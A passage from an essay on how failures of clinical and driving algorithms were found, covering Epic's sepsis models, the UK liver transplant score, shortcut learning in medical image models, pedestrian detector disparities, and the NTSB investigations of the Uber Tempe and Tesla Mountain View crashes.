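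Label leakage may explain only part of this fall, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less information. At the first treatment order, the typical record of a patient with sepsis contained 22 clinical orders, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model lost 0.15 between the second and third rows of the table, of which perhaps 0.09 came from the harder task and 0.06 from the model's dependence on what clinicians were doing. That dependence seems real, but it explains less of the fall than the table alone suggests.

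Like the audit of the care-management score, this one needed only timestamped scores and orders, not the model's weights. But anyone with access to the formula would have found antibiotics among the predictors within minutes, so secrecy very likely slowed the diagnosis. The suspicion that the model's variables might explain its poor results became public in September 2021, in a headline on the news site STAT. The measurements in the table came out in February 2024.

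It is less clear that a published formula would have led to earlier detection. Antibiotics are a good sign that a patient has sepsis, so a doctor who saw a positive weight on them might well have approved. The problem lies in when the information enters the record, which the weights don't show.

Neither secrecy nor complexity can explain why so many of Epic's customers were slow to replace version 1 of its sepsis model, because the model's poor results had been public since 2021. Epic released version 2 in 2022, but on 4 December that year, a year and a half after the Michigan audit, a public health system in Houston switched on version 1. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to the system's two emergency departments in 2023. The alert caught 14.7% of the cases that the researchers counted over a six-hour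 window, and the median warning time was zero minutes. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

### Version 2, and how the scoring method changes the verdict

Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The result is much harder to follow than one weighted sum. Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 visits and stays at four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. Version 1, running silently on the same patients, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, version 2's AUROC was still about 0.80 to 0.90,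 so it doesn't share version 1's main weakness.

The less readable model was clearly better, but this is weak evidence that complexity helps, because Epic had also changed the definition of sepsis used in training, and each of the four health systems had tuned the new model on its own past patients. The researchers also excluded some difficult cases. Version 2 needs a blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour, so they left out patients who met the sepsis criteria before one was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

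Even so, most of its alerts were wrong. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin in the next twelve hours. The right threshold also ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results.

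Version 2's measured performance also depends on the evaluation method. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran an untuned copy on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston, without showing the scores to staff. They first used the common method, which gives each stay one score. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. This method gave an AUROC of 0.86.

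Then, to imitate what staff see, they took the highest score from the past two hours at every hour of the stay and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each correct one, compared with six under the first method. Finally, they assumed that each alert would silence further alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do to spare their staff. The AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alert often silenced a later correct one.

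Tuttle and colleagues argue that the common method overstates the model's accuracy. It ignores false alarms that a patient with sepsis set off long before falling ill, and patients without sepsis tend to go home sooner, which leaves less time for false alarms. The size of the gap between the two methods varies, however. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, over a twelve-hour horizon, and got 0.75 to 0.85 with their tuned copies. A hospital can reasonably use the common method to decide whether to put a patient on a watch list, but a nurse who has to answer every alert should care more about the scores for individual predictions.

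An auditor could therefore report either 0.86 or 0.53 for the same model and the same patients. Disclosing the model's weights wouldn't show which figure to believe, because that depends on what the hospital decides it wants the alerts for.

### A published formula for allocating livers

The liver score is the closest case to a test of whether openness helps people detect failures. The United Kingdom introduced its National Liver Offering Scheme on 20 March 2018, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. For most adults on the waiting list, the scheme ranks patients by a Transplant Benefit Score, which uses 21 facts about the recipient and seven about the donor, as *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* explains. The score is the patient's estimated survival over the next five years with the transplant, minus the estimate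 without it. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, the scheme's developers, Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describe the two underlying statistical models and simulate how the score would have allocated livers.

The UK's formula for matching livers to transplant patients produced an absurd result for years, although anyone with statistical training could have examined the formula. According to *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, it predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. Cancer patients therefore seemed to need a transplant less, and the score rarely allocated them a liver in the scheme's first three years. Attia and colleagues described the problem in *The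 Lancet* in 2023.

Reading the weights would not have revealed this fault, because the formula has separate regressions for patients with and without cancer. In regressions of this type, a patient's chance of still being alive at time t is

S(t) = S₀(t)^r.

Here S₀(t) is the baseline chance of survival for a reference patient, and r is the patient's relative risk, calculated from the weighted test results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the one-year baseline is 0.70 in the model for patients without cancer and 0.85 in the model for patients with it, perhaps because the cancer patients in the data had healthier livers. A patient whose blood results double the risk then has a 0.70² = 49% chance of surviving the year without cancer and a 0.85² = 72% chance with it. A doctor checking the weights could miss this, because every weight in both models can look sensible and neither model has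 a weight for cancer. Finding the problem requires running the same patient through both models and comparing the results. The error in the pneumonia model that linked asthma to low risk was easier to catch, because asthma was one of the model's variables.

Not everyone agrees that giving patients with cancer lower priority was a mistake. A reader's comment under the article by Narayanan and colleagues cites a reply in *The Lancet* by Raj and colleagues, who point out that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer comes back. That may justify the lower priority, but not a formula that predicts a longer life for the same patient if they have cancer.

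NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, repaired the score before the letter in *The Lancet*, by updating the estimates behind it on 4 October 2022. In its *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), the patients' charity PSC Support attributes the correction for cancer patients to the scheme's routine monitoring, and asks whether the correction has worked. So people seem to have noticed the fault by looking at who got livers, four and a half years after the launch, and not by studying the formula.

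The other fault concerns age. The formula counts only survival over the next five years, so it leaves out anything a patient would gain after that. With a transplant, most groups of patients can expect to live about 4.5 of those five years. Suppose that without one, a 30-year-old would live another 2.5 years and a 65-year-old one more year. The formula calculates a gain of 2 years for the younger patient and 3.5 for the older, so the older patient gets the liver. If they would actually live another 35 and 12 years with the transplant, the true gains are 32.5 and 11 years.

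A patient group explained this problem in an official consultation in 2015, three years before the scheme began. Knowing what the formula was designed to predict was enough to find the fault. The developers had chosen five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. They launched the scheme with the five-year limit and kept that limit in the 2022 revision.

The issue became widely known in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who had discovered the score by accident. Her liver doctors lacked basic knowledge of it, and the health service repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand an explanation. She learned how it affected younger patients from a web calculator built by a surgeon, Ewen Harrison, and his team. A 2024 modelling study, quoted by PSC Support, confirmed the pattern. It found that some older patients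 who were not ill enough to qualify for the waiting list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with very severe disease.

The scheme's overall results gave little cause for alarm. In the year after joining the list, between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. Such averages can hide harm to one group. Unlike the five-year limit, which had been there from the first day, another fault appeared suddenly. On 11 September 2019, an untested software change altered the list of patients matched to livers, and staff removed the change eight days later.

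A formal review of the scheme followed. The British Liver Trust, another charity, said the review's report was due in summer 2025. Late that year, NHS Blood and Transplant was still evaluating what changes were needed. In July 2026, *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* still described the score as the basis for offering livers to patients on the elective list.

Openness alone did not lead to quick detection of the cancer fault. It allowed the age fault to be diagnosed very early, but the people in charge didn't act on the diagnosis. Publishing the formula also did little for patients like Meredith until someone built a tool for entering their own details. This fits the theoretical argument for querying a model instead of reading it.

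### Scores that nobody has audited

These cases can't show how common such failures are. All three scores were widely used, and the audits of the American scores began at academic hospitals with researchers who could link the data. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly start using sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients. A score that a small company sells to a few rural hospitals could be much worse than version 1 without any published study reporting it. But researchers may prefer to audit scores they already suspect, in which case the published audits make hospital scores look worse than they typically are.

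Audits can also miss failures in the scores they do examine. The four-system test of version 2 counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If both the model and the clinicians missed a case, it counted as a true negative. The alerts may also have prompted clinicians to order some of those cultures and antibiotics, which would make the model look more accurate.

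An audit also cannot establish how soon someone would have caught the same fault in a transparent version of the model. If Epic had published the model's weights in 2018, a critic might have objected that same week to the use of antibiotics as an input, or hundreds of hospitals might have looked at the weights and found them reasonable.

The audits show more about what companies would have to make public. A rule requiring them to disclose their models' variables would have revealed that antibiotics were among them. It would have revealed the cost label and the five-year limit only if it also covered what the models were trained to predict.

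## Laboratory tests of medical image models and pedestrian detectors

Laboratory researchers usually have full access to the models they study, so when they struggle to explain a failure, the reason is probably the model's complexity rather than secrecy. Except for a skin cancer classifier with European approval, the models in these studies were research models that were never used to guide a patient's treatment or steer a car.

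### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project rejected them anyway.

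Another of the project's methods produced readable rules, including one that rated pneumonia patients with a history of asthma as less likely to die than the others. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

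So people found the fault by reading a different model from the one they were worried about. Nobody found the rule in the neural network, and Caruana (2017) claims only that the network "probably" learned it too, which seems a safe guess because both models learned from similar records. The researchers could have checked by changing "asthma" from no to yes in a patient's record and running the network again, but they needed to see the readable rule to think of that test. They also knew several ways to remove the asthma problem from the network. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned, for instance about pregnant women, who may also get extra care.

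Counting deaths probably wouldn't have exposed this fault, even among asthmatics alone or at another hospital that also gave asthmatics intensive care. Whether the rule is a fault depends on the model's use. In the slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana describes the same model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before it guides treatment.

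Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 variables, to see whether a readable model could match the accuracy of the complex ones. They used a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which for a yes-or-no outcome has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here β₀ is a constant, and each fⱼ is a curve that shows how much one variable, such as age, adds to or subtracts from the risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of variables, and people can read it as a coloured grid. Logistic regression is the special case with only straight lines and no pairs. The curves can take almost any shape, so the model can represent a risk that stays flat until age 50 and then climbs. Because the contributions add up, a doctor can examine them one at a time.

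The finished model had 46 curves and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests (averages of many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the readable model was about as accurate as they were.

The asthma pattern appeared again, but this time it was easy to repair because a doctor could delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Other terms also looked suspicious. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve was odd because 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, the dataset's code for a normal or unmeasured rate. The model made these oddities visible, but someone with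 medical knowledge still had to decide which were dangerous.

This is good evidence for Rudin's position, at least for tables of meaningful variables. It doesn't carry over easily to images. An X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 has about 50,000 pixels, and a separate risk curve for each would be useless to a doctor.

### Hospital tags, chest drains and surgical ink

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested it on new images from both places and on images from a third hospital network, in Indiana.

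| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai together, ranked by hospital without looking at the images | 0.861 |

The result in the last row explains the one in the first. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. More than nine in ten of the pneumonia cases therefore came from Mount Sinai, while eight in ten of the other images came from the NIH. A model that recognises only the hospital can thus rank most pairs correctly. A network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

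The model did about as well in Indiana as at Mount Sinai alone, and better than at the NIH alone. The paper presents the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana as a failure to generalise, but the 0.931 was already misleading, and scoring each hospital separately would have shown this without any outside data. The Indiana result is also imprecise, because only 39 of the images there had a pneumonia label.

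To confirm the cause, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network's AUROC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images. The experiment is convincing evidence of the cause, and it did not require interpreting any of the network's seven million weights.

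A network could distinguish images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its wards without error, and the researchers found out why only by looking through the images by hand. The emergency department used another manufacturer's machines, and the hospital had stored those images with black and white reversed and with distinctive text about a portable scanner. So even a model built for one hospital can learn to rely on cues that identify the department, which correlate with how ill its patients are.

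Many developers of Covid-19 models repeated the mistake of pooling different sources, taking their Covid images from one collection and their comparison images from another. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray*, a study from Lombardy, reports that most of the published papers it reviewed used a comparison collection of X-rays from children aged one to five. A model could then do well by telling adults from small children.

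In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and tested them on images from other hospitals, where accuracy fell sharply. The drop revealed a problem but not its cause. Heat maps then highlighted areas outside the lungs, such as text markers and the shoulders.

A bright patch over the shoulder could reflect the bones, the patient's posture or the exposure. The researchers therefore trained a generative network to make Covid-negative images look Covid-positive, and vice versa. Comparing each original with its altered version showed what had changed, such as the text or the position of the shoulders. But a generative network learns how two sets of images differ, and the classifier may not use those differences. The researchers got more direct evidence by editing the suspected features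 in real X-rays and observing the classifier's output. Later researchers have similarly used generated images to audit skin classifiers.

Testing on outside images revealed the failure, and the explanations helped to diagnose it. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that outside tests are not enough, because a shortcut that also works at the new hospital leaves the accuracy unchanged. They want explanations to be required for clinical use. Their evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, that explanations are useful for suggesting possible faults to people who then test for them. Tests on new images don't always lead to a quick diagnosis. When Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, tested a Covid model on a second set of X-rays from the same institution, its AUROC was 0.67 instead of 0.76, and they tried four changes to the training to explore the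 discrepancy.

A model that detects pneumothorax can use chest drains as a shortcut, which outside tests would probably miss. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors treat a serious one by inserting a tube, called a chest drain. Many of the X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" in the NIH collection show patients who already have a drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) had these images relabelled according to whether a drain was visible. The model's AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. It therefore did worse on patients who may not have been diagnosed yet, for whom a hospital would need it most.

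Hidden stratification means that a single label covers subgroups on which a model performs very differently. Breaking the results down by group revealed the fault, but someone first had to think of the group and go through the images, because the dataset didn't record drains. The difficulty came more from missing records than from the model's complexity. Zech and colleagues point out that a model relying on a feature of common medical practice may generalise well to other hospitals and still be of little clinical use.

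For *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues in Heidelberg tested whether a mole classifier relied on surgical ink, the shortcut that D'Amour and colleagues mention. The classifier, the only product among these models, was approved as a medical device in Europe. It correctly identified 84% of the harmless moles as harmless in images without ink, but only 46% in images with ink. Cropping out the ink removed the problem.

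This contrastive test required only a pen and the finished product, not access to the weights or training data. Once someone suspected the ink, neither the model's secrecy nor its complexity prevented the test. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) passed on the advice to keep ink out of the images, which protects patients even if the manufacturer changes nothing. The study doesn't show how many patients in ordinary clinics had already received a false alarm because of ink.

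### Missed diagnoses and the signal for race

Sometimes the relevant groups are already in the records. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained research models on large public X-ray collections and counted how often the models labelled a sick patient as having no finding (*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*). This error was more common for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

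Breaking down the results by group was enough to detect the disparity, but its cause is disputed. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that the groups differ in how common each disease is and possibly in how accurate the labels are. Software had extracted most of the labels from radiologists' reports. If the software missed a disease more often in one group's reports, the measured error rates would differ even for a perfect model. Using the same threshold for every group can also miss more cases in a group whose scores are lower overall. Settling the dispute would take better labels, ideally from doctors who looked at the patients' later records as well as the X-ray. Nobody could settle it by reading the network's weights.

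Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, which radiologists can't do. The researchers tested the obvious explanations, such as body-mass index, breast density and differences in disease, but none accounted for the result. The networks still did well when the researchers filtered out the fine detail or the coarse shapes, in some cases on images that a person could hardly recognise as X-rays.

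Of these studies, this one is the best evidence that complexity can prevent an explanation. The researchers had the networks, the images and the patients' records, and they edited the inputs extensively, but they still couldn't locate the cue the networks used. However, they had trained these networks to predict race, and a network trained to find disease might contain the same information without using it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which clinical models often encoded age or sex, though this didn't always make their predictions unfair.

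Two years later, Lotter (2024) partly explained this result in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*. Image cropping, contrast settings and the view of the chest all influenced the networks' predictions of race. Choosing a separate decision threshold for each view also reduced the gap in missed diagnoses, without using the patient's race. Part of the signal therefore seems to come from how hospitals take and process the images, as with the hospital tags that Zech's team found, but the rest remains unexplained.

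The same year, Yang, Zhang and colleagues found in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that disease models which encoded more demographic information tended to have larger accuracy gaps between groups. Developers could reduce the gaps on data like their own training data, but the corrected models often weren't the fairest at other hospitals. A correction that works where the developers tested it may therefore fail elsewhere, so each new hospital needs its own breakdown of accuracy by group.

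Newer work tries to find cues that people can't see. Achara's team compares three networks. One is the model under suspicion, trained to find a disease. The second looks for the same disease but has training data balanced by, say, sex. The third predicts sex. A heat-map method scores each region of the image for each network, and the researchers rank the regions by importance, giving the lists u for the suspect model, w for the balanced one and v for the one that predicts sex. They then calculate a partial correlation, which is the correlation between u and v after removing whatever w can explain:

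shortcut score = corr(u − û(w), v − v̂(w)),

where û(w) and v̂(w) are the best linear predictions of u and v from w. A high score means that the suspect model pays attention to the regions that are informative about sex, beyond what finding the disease would require. The correlation is a sum over regions, so the researchers can map which regions contribute most. They tried this on chest X-rays and on brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, and in both cases the score responded to how strongly sex and disease were associated in the training data. In an earlier paper, they had found that models for diagnosing Alzheimer's from brain scans exploited cues to race as well as sex.

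Averaging over a whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some of the images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) instead calculated the score for each image and grouped images with similar maps. Error rates differed between the groups, so an auditor could start with those with the highest. To check the maps, the researchers hid the regions supposedly relevant to the disease, and accuracy fell substantially. Suppressing the shortcut regions and amplifying the disease regions inside the network generally reduced the differences between groups.

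These methods still rely on heat maps, so the theoretical doubts about attribution apply to them, although the masking experiments partly answer those doubts. They also require an auditor to name the attribute in advance and to have it on record for the training images. An auditor who suspects that a model uses sex can look for the relevant regions, but the methods help much less if the auditor has never thought of chest drains. Finding a region is also only part of a diagnosis, as the shoulder regions in DeGrave's study showed, and it is even less informative when a person can't see anything unusual there.

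### Pedestrian detectors

A pedestrian detector draws a box around each person in a picture. Researchers score it by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by hand. They divide the area that two boxes share by the total area the two cover, and count the detection as correct if the result exceeds a threshold.

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, tested eight versions of two well-known detectors on pictures from American roads. They and paid annotators had sorted the pedestrians who appeared larger in the pictures into lighter- and darker-skinned groups. They measured average precision, which rises when a detector finds more people and falls when it draws false boxes. With a strict overlap threshold of 75%, the average score was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. At a threshold of 50%, the figures were 92.0%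 and 91.4%.

So the detectors detected both groups about equally often but placed the boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people. A poorly placed box could cause a car to miscalculate where a person is standing, but that is probably less dangerous than failing to detect the person.

The main test also included only 100 darker-skinned people. The researchers calculated that a score for this group could be off by as much as 17 points, and that confirming a five-point gap would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. The gap appeared consistently across models and training runs, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but all the models were tested on the same few pedestrians.

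Wilson and colleagues then looked for a cause by changing the data and the training, without trying to interpret the networks. Leaving out people who were partly hidden didn't close the gap. At night the detector they tested did better on darker-skinned people, but the night pictures included only 15 of them. The training data contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people, so the researchers retrained a detector with errors on darker-skinned people counting three times as much. The strict score rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people, so most of the gap remained. Researchers lacked a consistent way to tell whether a model was biased or the pictures of one group were harder. *ICON²* (2023) addressed this with a method for comparing groups while controlling for crowds and other difficulties in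 the scene.

In August 2023, a larger study, *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), tested eight detectors on 8,311 pictures from four collections. Four of the detectors specialised in pedestrians, and the other four also recognised cars and other objects. The first version of the paper reported that the miss rate was 19.67 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and 7.52 points higher for darker-skinned than for lighter-skinned pedestrians. In the later version, the gap is 20.14 points for children but only 0.44 for skin tone.

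The paper gives no reason for the change, but a mistake in the first run of the general detectors seems the most likely explanation. Nearly all of the original skin-tone gap came from two of them, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which each missed 38.78% of darker-skinned pedestrians but only 8% to 11% of lighter-skinned ones. The other six detectors had an average gap of about a quarter of a percentage point. The later version compares skin tones at three levels of image contrast. Across the six comparisons for YOLOX and RetinaNet, darker-skinned people were missed more often in only one, and by less than a percentage point. The miss rates for children also differ between the versions for all four general detectors, while those for the four specialised detectors are identical to two decimal places, so the researchers evidently reran or rescored the general detectors.

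The corrected result fits the earlier study better than it might seem. Li and colleagues used the skin-tone labels that Wilson's team had published and counted a detection at 50% overlap, a threshold at which Wilson's team had also found almost no difference. Li and colleagues have replaced their figure of 7.52 points, so it is no longer evidence that detectors overlook darker-skinned people.

The result for children is much more reliable. In the later version, the eight detectors missed about 44% of the children and 24% of the adults on average, and all eight did worse on children. Only 591 of the labelled pedestrians were children, but the gap persisted when the researchers reduced the number of adults to a fifth. The gap was slightly larger at night (25.48 percentage points) than by day (22.45).

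The likely cause is size, since children take up fewer pixels and the pedestrians that the detectors missed also tended to be small. Comparing children with adults whose bounding boxes are the same size would test this more directly. Even if size explains the gap, a child would still be in more danger than an adult at the same distance from the car.

Both studies found these differences by breaking down the results by group, and neither established a fault in any car on the road, because the detectors were public research models. A miss in one picture doesn't mean that a car would hit the person, since a car's cameras take many pictures a second and it may have radar or laser sensors as well. Georgia Tech, where Wilson's team worked, acknowledged that the team had been unable to examine the models and training data that the self-driving industry uses. Li and colleagues had to label more than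 20,000 pedestrians by age before they could compare children with adults. A carmaker could do the same with its own detectors and pictures, but outsiders can't while the models remain secret.

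## Crash and incident investigations of driving systems

After a serious crash, investigators can often get records that carmakers don't share with outside researchers. How well they can diagnose the crash depends on what the car recorded and whether its maker hands over the recording.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The modular system labelled each object it detected, predicted where the object would go, and planned a path around it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't regulate companies, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in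 its *Vehicle Automation Report*.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
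| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a "goal" that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of following that lane. Whenever the label changed, the system ignored the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new, stationary object. If the label lasted until the next measurement, the system predicted that she would travel along the lane. It tracked her for more than five seconds without detecting that she was crossing the road. It also had no goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so the right label would not have fully solved the problem.

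The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a feature called action suppression held back the brakes for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently. Volvo's own emergency braking was off, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

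The recorded speeds give a rough idea of how much each fault mattered. The car was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact and could have stopped in about 42 within Uber's braking limits, so a correct prediction then might just have saved her. At 1.2 seconds it was about 22 metres away and could no longer stop. Full braking from there would have cut the impact speed to roughly 23 mph if the system had let braking force build up as quickly as it could after Uber's later changes.

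The reason the labels kept changing is less clear. The NTSB writes that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk, and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* similarly reports that the system couldn't recognise pedestrians outside crosswalks. But the NTSB also describes how the system predicted paths for people it had continually recognised as pedestrians away from crosswalks, so it must have been able to apply the label there. The investigators could follow the messages between components in detail, but they did not explain what in the perception software produced the wrong labels.

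Uber could repair the system without that explanation. It made the software keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and it removed action suppression. When Uber replayed the sensor data through its September 2018 software, the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. This was Uber's own simulation, and the new version included other changes, so the result doesn't show which change would have saved her.

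### Why Uber's earlier incidents gave no warning

Between September 2016 and the fatal crash, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, but these were a poor guide to this fault. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, and in two, a passing pedestrian damaged an Uber car that had stopped. In another, an operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, and in the last, the Uber car hit a bent bicycle-lane post that stuck out into its lane. The collision with the post might have led someone to ask how the system handled objects partly in its way, but none of the 37 resembled a collision with a person walking across the road.

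Near misses would have been more informative. Uber could have collected them, since operators could tag odd behaviour on a tablet and the company regularly reviewed video from its cars. But its engineers had chosen to suppress braking, and they could have asked what the system would do if someone crossed in the middle of a block without waiting for a near miss. These parts of the system were not opaque to the people who built them, but the company had no procedure that required anyone to ask the question.

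IEEE Spectrum reports that Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no separate operational safety division. In October 2017, it cut the number of operators per car from two to one. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the NTSB identifies the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It lists as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, and attributes all three to a poor safety culture. It also lists Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

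That statement of cause mentions none of the software faults. The omission is understandable, because test software is bound to have faults and the operator was there to catch them. Uber had also changed the software by then, and the NTSB's one recommendation to the company was to finish setting up a safety management system. Readers can reasonably draw different causes from the same record, depending on whether they want to know why the car didn't brake or how to prevent another death.

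### Tesla in Mountain View and Key Largo

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it. On 23 March 2018, five days after the crash in Tempe, a Model X on Autopilot drifted out of its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California. It entered the paved wedge where an exit lane splits off and hit the damaged crash cushion at the end of the concrete barrier, killing its driver, Walter Huang.

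The NTSB's 2020 report on the crash, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation and a Crash Attenuator*, relied on the car's logs, which investigators needed Tesla's help to decode. The logs showed clearly what determined the car's speed. Huang had set the cruise control to 75 mph, but the car had been going slower because it was following another vehicle. Once it had steered into the wedge, it had no vehicle ahead to follow, so it accelerated from 62 to about 71 mph in the last three seconds. It did not brake, and it detected no hands on the wheel for the last six seconds.

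The logs were less useful for explaining the steering. The NTSB attributed the error to limitations in the vision software's ability to keep the car in the correct lane. This finding identifies the component at fault, and worn lane markings are a plausible reason for its mistake, but it doesn't show how the software arrived at the wrong path. The finding on braking was more definite, because Tesla had not designed the collision-avoidance system to detect that kind of barrier. The NTSB's probable cause combined the steering error with Huang's distraction (probably by a game on his phone), his overreliance on Autopilot, and Tesla's ineffective monitoring of whether drivers were paying attention.

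Before the crash, Huang had told his family that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier on earlier trips. He had noticed the fault and could usually correct it, but engineers cannot learn from one driver's complaint to relatives that a car misreads a particular junction.

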